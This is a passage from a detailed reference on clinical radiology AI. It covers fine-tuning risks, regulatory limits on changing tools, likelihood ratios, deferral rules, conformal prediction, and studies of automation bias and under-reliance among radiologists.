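Rad AI funded the study, and its employees designed the study and analysed the results with a Moffitt radiologist who is also affiliated with the company. When independent radiologists rated the same cases, their agreement on correctness was barely better than chance (0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Phadke and colleagues attribute this to real differences in judgement. Such low agreement also means that the study could easily have missed a difference in accuracy.

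The other result concerns a model that reads images, but so far it is known only from a company press release announcing a poster for the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. SimonMed, a US chain of imaging centres, took an experimental model that drafts chest X-ray reports, fine-tuned it on more than 150,000 of its own examinations, and tested it on consecutive patients from 143 centres. The company reports that sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a "modest reduction" in specificity, for which it gives no figure.

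Lowering the threshold could produce a trade-off like this without any training. In Rudolph and colleagues' outpatients, lowering the nodule threshold from 0.186 to 0.089 raised sensitivity from 68.8% to 81.3% and reduced specificity from 87.5% to 77.7%. (Only 16 of those patients had nodules, so the gain was two more detections.) A report-writing model may have no visible threshold, but training it on new reports that mention nodules more often may simply make it more likely to mention them.

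SimonMed's model may have improved, since an 18-point gain in sensitivity is large if specificity fell only slightly. To show this, the company would have to compare the old and new versions at the same specificity. If the original model could also have reached 80.8% sensitivity by flagging a few more patients, the fine-tuning added little for nodules.

### Four ways fine-tuning goes wrong

Fine-tuning can make a model lose existing skills. Training on small clots changes parameters that the model also uses to find large ones, and the new cases may contain nothing that corrects the damage. Testing on the locked original cases reveals the loss if those cases cover every finding the tool reports, not just the one the hospital set out to improve.

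Fine-tuning can also improve a tool's average accuracy while making it less accurate for one group of patients. If most of the training scans come from older men, the tool may become less accurate for young women. Hospitals can check for this by comparing the old and new versions within each group, but they need many cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. They say this would require 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their own data it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Most hospitals will have to pool cases or accept that they can only detect large losses in accuracy.

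New errors can hide behind a better total as well. In this invented example, the old and new versions of a tool read the same 200 scans with clots:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 155 | 15 |
| Old version missed it | 25 | 5 |

Sensitivity rises from 85% to 90%, but the new version misses 15 clots that the old one found, and a radiologist who has learned what the tool is good at won't expect those misses. Someone should look at all 15 scans. The hospital may accept the change if the missed clots are tiny and at the edge of the lung, but it shouldn't if several are large and in a main artery, even though the new version finds more clots overall. The improvement may also be due to chance, because two equally good versions would differ by this much about 15% of the time.

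The hardest failure to see comes from training a tool on labels that its own errors have influenced. Suppose a tool misses a clot, and the radiologist relies on the absence of a flag and reports that there is no clot. If the hospital later trains the tool on its reports, that scan teaches the tool to treat similar clots as normal. Training can also reinforce false flags that radiologists accept. Each round then raises the concordance between the tool and the reports, which looks like improvement, while the errors they share become entrenched.

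Testing on reports written with the AI in view won't reveal the problem, so radiologists have to relabel a random sample of scans without seeing the AI reading, as in local testing. The hospital can also train on reports from before it installed the tool, or on biopsies and follow-up scans. For every report, it should record whether an AI reading was on the screen, since nobody can work that out reliably years later.

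### Who may change the tool

Unlike testing, retraining changes the device that the manufacturer supplied. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* places threshold changes between the two. They may be permissible, depending on the product and the hospital's own rules, while retraining or fine-tuning will almost always require the manufacturer's involvement and a regulatory review.

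The instructions for use are the first place to look for a tool's permitted thresholds. In the second Grampian study, Kheiron supplied Mia with four preset thresholds. Choosing among settings that a manufacturer offers is ordinary use of a product. Setting a value outside the permitted range is much closer to modifying the product. So is writing a program that converts the tool's scores before radiologists see them, because that program affects the diagnosis.

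In the United States, a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the plan. A plan could, for example, allow new thresholds for individual hospitals if sensitivity stays above a stated minimum on a set number of local cases. It wouldn't let the manufacturer add a disease that the plan didn't mention.

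The plan belongs to the manufacturer and does not give a hospital the right to retrain the tool on its own. If it did retrain the tool, the FDA's clearance would no longer describe the software its radiologists were using, and the manufacturer could reasonably refuse responsibility for the results. Before buying a product, a department should ask whether it has such a plan, what changes the plan covers and how the manufacturer will announce them.

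The EU gives hospitals more freedom, under strict conditions. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without the usual conformity assessment. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital needs a quality management system, technical documentation, a public declaration and a review of experience in clinical use. The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

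The hospital must also justify its claim that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. A careful local test could support this claim if all the available products did badly on the hospital's patients. A preference for its own model would not be enough. The ban on transfers matters for small hospitals because those that train a model together may be separate legal entities.

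A European hospital that alters a commercial tool in a way that may affect its compliance can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations under Article 16 of the same regulation. Most departments are therefore safer giving the manufacturer labelled cases and a clear account of the failure, while keeping the locked test cases to themselves. The manufacturer can then change the tool lawfully, and the hospital can check the new version on scans the manufacturer has never seen.

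## Deciding whether to rely on the AI in a single case

A tool that passes its local test will still misread some scans. Its sensitivity and specificity don't show which ones, because they describe groups of patients. A doctor treating one patient has to estimate how likely that patient is to have the disease, given the AI reading.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more common that result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. A tool that either flags a scan or doesn't has two:

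Likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

The clot-detection tool in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so its ratios are 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105. The doctor takes the chance of a clot before the scan, called the prior probability, turns it into odds and multiplies:

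Odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

New odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

New probability = new odds ÷ (1 + new odds)

A prior probability of 10% gives odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11. A flag from the AI raises the odds to 2, which is a probability of 67%.

| Chance of a clot before the scan | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |

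The emergency doctor estimates the prior from the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests. Local records give a starting point. If 12% of a hospital's scans for suspected clots show a clot, 12% is a reasonable prior for a typical patient, and a swollen leg would raise it.

The same AI reading can therefore justify different actions for different patients. Suppose an alert reaches the emergency doctor's phone before a radiologist has opened the scan. If the patient is struggling to breathe and the chance of a clot is now 89%, the doctor may reasonably start treatment while waiting for the report. If the chance is only 27%, the flag is probably false, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so it makes more sense to ask a radiologist to read the scan at once. The starting risk also matters when the AI doesn't flag the scan. The patient who started at 30% still has a 4.3% chance of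 a clot, which is higher than the other patient's 2% chance before the scan.

These ratios are averages over all kinds of clot. If the tool finds only 60% of small clots, the absence of a flag lowers a 10% chance of a small clot to 4.5%, rather than the 1.2% given by the average ratio.

### When the radiologist has already looked

This calculation is wrong if the prior already includes what the radiologist saw in the same images. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint dark gap in an artery and puts the chance of a clot at 30%, because many such gaps are only poorly mixed dye. The tool flags the scan, and multiplying the odds by 18 gives a chance of 89%. But the tool has probably flagged the same gap, so this counts the gap twice. If the tool flags 95% of such gaps when they are clots and 60% when they are dye, the likelihood ratio for this kind of image is only 1.6, and the chance of a clot rises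 to just 40%.

The same thing happens with misses. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The radiologist and the tool each miss ten of the clots, and the radiologist raises no false alarms.

| | Independent errors | Six misses in common |
|---|---|---|
| Clots that both miss | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of a clot if the radiologist sees none and the tool doesn't flag | 0.1% | 0.7% |
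| Chance of a clot if the radiologist sees none and the tool flags | 17% | 8% |

The AI's flag had a 67% chance of being correct before anyone read the scan, but only an 8% to 17% chance now that the radiologist has disagreed with it. That is high enough to justify looking at the scan again, but far too low to show that the radiologist was wrong.

Studies of breast screening suggest that radiologists and AI make some of the same errors. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that double reading had missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites the study as showing that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

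Radiologists and AI tools also miss different cancers. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports on 12 interval cancers in Australia. Expert reviewers judged that radiologists had missed visible signs in five of them, and the tool had given all five its top score. In Norway, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 24 cancers that radiologists had found although the tool scored them 7 or lower out of 10. Reviewers judged that five of these were visible enough to count as misses by the tool.

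Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often clinicians and a tool make errors on the same cases before it adopts the tool. Clinicians read a set of cases unaided, the tool reads the same cases, and the hospital counts the cases that only the clinician, only the tool, or both got wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the tool in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the tool's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, about half the actual rate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the difference between the actual and expected rates, here about 0.8 percentage points, and points out that two equally accurate readers add little to each other if they get almost the same cases wrong.

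Amoei and colleagues wrote about language models, but the count works for imaging tools too. Their suggested pass mark looks unworkable. A tool fails if the overlap in errors is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, but by their own calculation a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital should also count misses and false alarms separately. If both readers make more errors on diseased scans than on healthy ones, their errors will coincide more often than the multiplication predicts, even if their misses are unrelated.

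Doctors may count the same evidence twice even when they make no explicit calculation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats AI advice as independent, although it rests partly on evidence the person already has. The advice helps when the overlap is small, but when the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak tool makes decisions worse. When the overlap is heavy, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with AI advice. The paper is theoretical and includes no patient data, but it explains how an informative reading could do harm.

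Tools that read text can add to the problem. If the referral mentions a swollen leg, the tool may already have used the symptom on which the doctor based the prior. A tool that sees the radiologist's draft is even less independent. In an analysis of 58 cases cited by Amoei and colleagues, a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

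### Disease rates by score band

A flag covers a wide range of scores. In the first table of this reference, the clot tool flagged 135 patients, and 90 of them (67%) had a clot. Suppose 55 of these patients scored between 0.60 and 0.79, and 20 of them had a clot. The other 80 scored higher, and 70 of them had a clot. The chance of a clot would then be 36% in the lower band and 88% in the upper one, so the 67% average would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

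A department can find such rates by grouping its past examinations by score. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports them for a mammography tool with three risk categories. The table shows how many cancers radiologists found per 1,000 examinations.

| | Low | Intermediate | Elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.6 | 10.4 | 136.0 |
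| Earlier breast surgery | 0.7 | 8.1 | 48.5 |
| Biopsy clip only | 0.8 | 5.8 | 49.4 |

About one in seven women in the comparison group with an elevated reading had cancer, but only about one in 20 of those who had had breast surgery or had a clip (a small metal marker left after a biopsy). Cancer was only slightly rarer in these women overall. The main difference is that the tool put about 6% of them in the elevated category, twice the share in the comparison group, perhaps because scars and clips can resemble signs of cancer. The estimates for the surgery and clip groups are rough because the groups are smaller. For women with earlier surgery, the 95% confidence interval runs from 25 to 93 cancers per 1,000 elevated readings.

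A band's rate already includes the local prevalence, so it applies to a typical patient and nobody should multiply it by a prior. For a patient at unusually high or low risk, the doctor needs the band's likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio of a band = share of diseased patients in the band ÷ share of healthy patients in the band

For the clot tool, the likelihood ratio is (70/100) ÷ (10/900) = 63 in the upper band and (20/100) ÷ (35/900) = 5.1 in the lower one. A flag in the upper band raises a 2% prior probability of a clot to 56%, and a flag in the lower band raises it to about 10%. If the doctor knows only that the tool flagged the scan, the probability is 27%.

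The cancer rate is hardest to measure in low score bands. If a department finds no cancers among 500 low-scoring mammograms, the true rate could still be about 6 per 1,000, roughly the average for everyone screened. The rate also looks too low if the department counts only cancers found at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found only 1.8% of screen-detected cancers among the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores. The 10% with the highest scores included 93% of screen-detected cancers but only 38% of interval cancers.

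### Rules that learn when to defer

Score bands describe the tool alone. A deferral rule also takes account of how well clinicians do at each score, and leaves the case to them when they are more likely to be right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe the best-known example, CoDoC, which a team mostly from Google published in a journal the following year. It works with an existing tool and doesn't change it:

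1. Researchers collect past cases, each with the AI score, the clinician's reading and the true answer.
2. They estimate how often the AI and the clinician were right at each score, smoothing the results because few cases have exactly the same score.
3. They choose how much weight to give sensitivity and how much to give specificity.
4. If a new case has a score at which clinicians did better, the system sends it to them. Otherwise the AI reading stands.

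In a simulation on mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC deferred some cases to the usual double reading. Its specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading alone, and its sensitivity was slightly higher. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply about 20% fewer.

Researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial tools that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It improved the specificity of three by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but didn't help the two best. Even when the researchers trained the rule on the test cases themselves, which should have inflated its results, it barely improved on those two tools. Deferral helps only if clinicians are right about enough of the cases that the tool gets wrong, and if the score can be used to identify those cases.

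A rule based only on the score also leaves out things a radiologist would know. For women over 70, the mammography AI had much lower specificity than the radiologists. CoDoC deferred more of these women's examinations to radiologists, which recovered much of the lost specificity, but it did not outperform radiologists working alone.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical", which is fair. The radiologists had made their readings during routine work. If they saw only deferred cases, their worklist would be much harder and they might perform differently.

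In a later paper, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), the rule can choose the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI help. On 324 chest X-rays, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, a radiologist alone 91.9% and a radiologist with AI help 92.3%. A rule that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. With all three choices, the rule was right 97.5% of the time.

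That result is less useful for a single patient than it looks. The best rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture, as when it also had the AI's output. In effect, it had learned which reader to use for each of 14 findings, which a department could list in a table. Such a rule gives the same advice for every patient being checked for the same finding. The researchers also pooled the readings of several radiologists, so the rule couldn't learn any one person's strengths. On two larger collections, they simulated both the AI readings and the AI-assisted ones. They call their study the first test of such deferral on real human readings of medical images, but CoDoC had already used the recorded decisions of British and American radiologists.

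*DeferredSeg* (2026) extends deferral to the individual pixels of an outline, so an expert could correct part of a tumour's edge and leave the rest to the tool.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch rule based on a separate measure of each AI score's uncertainty. When the uncertainty is low, the AI decides alone. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The researchers set the uncertainty limits using half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI would have decided 38% of cases and made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, with little change in the rates of recall and cancer detection. Sarah Verboom, who led the work, suggests that women may find the rule more acceptable if radiologists review those recalls, and she wants a prospective trial.

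The evidence for CoDoC, the Oxford rule and the Dutch rule is all retrospective.

### Conformal prediction

Nina Kottler, the radiologist who wants specialists to oversee AI findings, tells Knowable Magazine that tools should report their confidence in each case as well as a yes or no. One method that seems to offer this is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers, usually a larger one when the case is less clear. It comes with a coverage guarantee:

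Probability that the set contains the true answer ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the user will accept, such as 10%. Suppose a tool divides lung nodules into benign, infection and cancer, and gives each answer a probability. A hospital has 19 past cases with known answers and wants 90% coverage:

1. For each case, it calculates 1 − the probability the tool gave to the true answer. A high result means the tool did badly.
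2. It sorts the 19 results from lowest to highest and takes number (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18. Say this is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the tool gives a new patient 85% for benign, 10% for infection and 5% for cancer, the set contains only "benign". If it gives 45% for benign, 20% for infection and 35% for cancer, the set contains "benign" and "cancer".

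The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the hospital ranks her result with the other 19. She has an 18 in 20 chance of taking one of the first 18 places, in which case her set contains the true answer.

Coverage is an average over patients, so it can hide large differences between groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a hypothetical skin tool whose sets of possible diagnoses contain the right answer for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients. If 95% of the patients are white, overall coverage is still just over 90%. In the paper's real test on seven skin conditions, coverage was too low for melanoma and higher than necessary for ordinary moles.

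In hospital records, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found lower coverage in several clinically important groups even though overall coverage met the target. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage across groups in images of skin and mouth lesions. Because results vary, a department has to check coverage in its own groups. It can calibrate each group separately, but this requires labelled cases from every group.

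Drift breaks the guarantee because new patients no longer resemble the calibration cases. If half the patients in the skin example were black, coverage would drop to 77% with no change in the tool. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same drop whenever a larger share of patients comes from a group that is harder for the tool to classify. New equipment can also lower coverage. When Mehrtens and colleagues used a tissue-slide model at clinics that weren't in its training data, coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating with 1,000 images from those clinics restored it.

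Small calibration sets are another weakness. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that actual coverage can fall below the stated level in use. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, about one hospital in 20 would have actual coverage below 77%. With 1,000 cases, about one in 20 would have coverage below roughly 88%.

For a single patient, the biggest mistake is to treat a set with one answer as 90% certain. Suppose a clot tool with 90% coverage returns "clot or no clot" for 50 of 100 scans. Those sets always contain the right answer, so the tool can be wrong on 10 of the other 50, and its single answers would then be right only 80% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against using conformal prediction to choose which readings to trust and see limited value in it for yes-or-no questions. Klontzas and colleagues are more positive about the method but note that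 few imaging applications use it in practice.

### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

None of these aids can tell a radiologist who is right about the scan on the screen. In the lung-clot comparison mentioned under local testing, the radiologists were right in most disagreements but not all, so a rule that always favoured one side would make avoidable errors. A department can instead work through the following steps and stop when one settles the question:

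1. The radiologist records her own reading, then looks again at the place the tool marked and compares it with neighbouring slices and earlier scans. If she recognises a harmless cause, such as a vein, she dismisses the flag. If she sees a clot that the tool didn't flag, she keeps her finding unless the images themselves give her a reason to change it.
2. If she is still unsure, or a mistake would be dangerous, a second radiologist reads the scan without knowing either answer. Amoei and colleagues also recommend an independent second clinician.
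3. If the two radiologists disagree, a third radiologist or a consensus conference reviews everything, including the AI reading, and decides.
4. If the images can't settle the matter, the patient has another test, such as a repeat CT scan, an ultrasound of the leg veins or, after a mammogram, an MRI scan.

Urgent treatment shouldn't wait for all four steps. The clinical team may have to act on the more dangerous possibility while a second radiologist reads the scan.

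The second look has to start with the location of the mark, because a tool can flag a patient who has cancer but mark the wrong place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a tool marked the correct place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. Radiologists also make this error. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5% for the AI and from 87.5% to 83.2% for the human readers when they had to find the right lesion and not just the right breast.

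A second look also can't reveal what the images don't show. The Norwegian review of AI marks included 120 interval cancers with the top AI score. The tool had marked the correct place in 93. Even knowing where the cancer was, reviewers found only 25 of these visible enough to class as missed or as showing significant signs. A radiologist who looked again at screening would often still have seen nothing and dismissed a correct mark.

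A very high AI score may justify further imaging even after radiologists have cleared a scan. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes a 2020 Swedish study of women whom two radiologists had cleared. The proposed rule would send those with very high AI scores for extra tests such as MRI, and it picked out many women who later turned out to have cancer. But the study was retrospective, so it couldn't show how many of those cancers an earlier MRI would have found, or how many healthy women it would have alarmed.

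Simpler rules for handling disagreement have been used in clinics. In the second Grampian study, radiologists reviewed mammograms that only the AI had flagged and found one extra cancer for about every 122 reviewed. PRAIM's safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after radiologists changed their minds. MASAI, the only randomised trial of the three, tested a whole screening arrangement, so it can't show how best to settle a particular disagreement.

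Programmes could also use the AI as one of the two independent readers, with arbitration when it disagrees with the radiologist. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 mammograms and found 30% to 44.8% less reading work, with cancer detection no worse than before by the study's margin. A simulation on old mammograms has no record of what an arbitrator would have said when the AI disagreed with two radiologists who had agreed with each other. (Whether clinicians follow any of these rules under pressure is a separate question.)

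### When the AI reading should carry no weight

A likelihood ratio applies only to the kind of examination on which someone measured it. In the following cases, neither a flag nor a missing flag should change the estimate:

- The question concerns a disease the tool doesn't look for. A missing clot flag is no evidence against a tumour.
- The patient is outside the intended group, such as a child whose scan went to a tool for adults.
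- The doctor ordered the examination for a different purpose. A low score from a screening tool doesn't make a lump in the breast less worrying. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, a small retrospective study at one centre, advises that a radiologist check even AI-negative mammograms if the woman has symptoms or has had earlier mammograms.
- The scanner, protocol or slice thickness is one that the manufacturer excludes or the hospital hasn't tested.
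- The images are incomplete, badly blurred or from the wrong patient.
- The tool returned an error or no reading at all.
- The manufacturer has changed the software or threshold, and the department hasn't checked the new version.

The radiologist then reads the examination as if the department had no tool. If she has already seen the tool's mark, she can check the spot, but any finding she reports must be based on the images. The scan's file usually records the patient's age, the scanner and the slice thickness, so the routing software can hold back some of these AI readings before anyone sees them, but it can't recognise a lump that nobody mentioned in the referral.

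## How clinicians respond to AI advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether human readers and AI catch each other's errors. Yet the steps for settling a disagreement, and the laws and guidelines that require human oversight, assume that a radiologist can recognise a wrong AI reading and set it aside.

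Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, leads clinicians to reject advice they should have accepted. Both are hard to measure, because a radiologist who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents (doctors training in radiology), counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so the count can include mistakes the residents would have made alone. Experiments are more informative when the same people read the same cases with and without AI.

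### Wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

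| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with misleading AI suggestions, inexperienced readers got two or three right on average, and very experienced readers got five or six. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that all three groups were equally easy to mislead when the suggested category was too low. Low suggestions are more worrying because a woman with cancer can be sent home as a result.

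The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. A tool that was wrong 30% of the time would also be unlikely to pass a local test, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. Because the AI was fake, the result is evidence about people and remains relevant as the software improves.

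Experience gave better protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless vessel shape as an aneurysm (a bulge that can burst). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the result may differ from the mammography one because an expert can check a marked vessel against known anatomy, whereas a BI-RADS category is a matter of judgement.

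Clinicians also respond in these ways to advice from people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

AI advice can also change how confident a doctor feels. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, researchers asked residents why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing the AI output. Those who changed the BI-RADS category gave various reasons, such as having overlooked a finding. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If a resident becomes more confident without seeing anything new in the images, the added confidence is based only on the AI output.

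### When the AI marks nothing

When an AI tool misses a cancer, it leaves no mark on the mammogram for the reader to check. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this problem in *Automation bias in action* with ten breast screening readers from England and the wider NHS, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read the mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had marked.

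AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results published in July 2026. On the 14 cancers the AI tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with AI. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These gaze changes are too small to explain much of the drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

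Surprisingly, median specificity on the normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39% when readers used it. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one of these mammograms when reading alone, but only two did with AI. The tool had given its marks on that mammogram suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and these low scores may have reassured readers.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so another possible explanation is that they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. That would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity even without automation bias. Results on the cases that the tool read correctly would help separate the two explanations.

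The 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the AI misses. Suppose a programme has 1,000 cancers and its tool misses 100 of them. If readers' sensitivity on those 100 falls from 71% to 39%, they miss 32 more cancers. If the tool's marks help them find an extra 4% of the other 900, they find 36 more. A tool can therefore cause serious automation bias and still raise the total number of cancers found, which rose with AI support in the MASAI trial. The women whose cancers are missed because of the tool are still worse off.

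Results were more favorable to AI in a study with fewer difficulties deliberately built into the test set. In the 2025 eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher area under the ROC curve with AI than without. According to RSNA, the study had 12 readers and found no evidence of a difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Radiologists may still have done worse with AI on the few cases where it was wrong, because the result is averaged over all cases.

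### Good advice that radiologists ignore

Under-reliance is less dramatic and may cost as much. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested it on prostate MRI, which even experienced radiologists find difficult. Eight practising radiologists each read 75 examinations, all with biopsy results. They recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and its outline of any suspected cancer, and then made a final decision. Altogether they made 600 readings:

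| First diagnosis and final decision | Readings | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI and kept the diagnosis | 416 | 304 |
| Agreed with the AI, then changed | 3 | 0 |
| Disagreed with the AI, then adopted its answer | 37 | 29 |
| Disagreed with the AI and kept the diagnosis | 144 | 64 |

The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 181 readings and switched to its answer in only 37 of them. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time. Their accuracy was 63.2% alone and 66.2% with AI, while the AI alone reached 69.3%. The difference between the AI and the assisted radiologists could be due to chance in this round, but it was statistically significant in a second round, where the AI scored 76.0% and the assisted radiologists 69.6%.

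Chen and colleagues call this under-reliance. That is fair if every error counts the same, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. In the second round, the radiologist's decision differed from the AI's in 173 readings. In 101 of them, the radiologist reported cancer where the AI had found none, and was right 15 times and wrong 86 times. That is about six false alarms for each cancer found, which some patients would accept if the next step is a biopsy. In the other 72, the radiologist dismissed the AI's cancer call, and was right 46 times but missed a cancer 26 times. The dismissals were right far more often, but they may well be the worse decisions under the net-benefit calculation used earlier for thresholds.

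The study was small, and its AI was not a commercial product. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a larger experiment with a stronger tool, in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. AI assistance modestly improved their performance, raising sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own. The experiment used chest X-rays and had 227 participants, according to a later paper on pulmonary embolism. Radiologists did not perform better on average when given the AI's predictions, but they did when given contextual information that the AI lacked. An August 2026 version by Agarwal and colleagues reports the same result.

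They trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading as independent of what they had already seen. The first mistake makes them underreact to the AI and the second makes them overreact, but the two don't cancel out. In an invented example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. If the AI has picked up something she overlooked, she should multiply the odds by 5, which gives 68%. If it is responding to a shadow she has already taken into account, she should multiply them by only 1.2, which gives 34%. A radiologist who multiplies by 2.2 every time ends up just under 50%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

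Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should go to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, has argued for separating the roles. The conclusion is too strong as a general rule because it comes from an experiment with one set of AI predictions, and assisted reading has since done better than unassisted reading in a large randomised screening trial. The paper may still be right about the two mistakes, since a stronger tool can improve results even when people use its advice badly.

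In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI help. This doesn't contradict the aneurysm result, because an experienced reader may resist bad advice better but also have less to gain from good advice, and the two effects can offset each other. Each radiologist's benefit is also measured as the difference between two scores from a limited number of cases, so chance will obscure any pattern. A department that wants to give AI help only to the radiologists who need it therefore has to test whether it helps each one.

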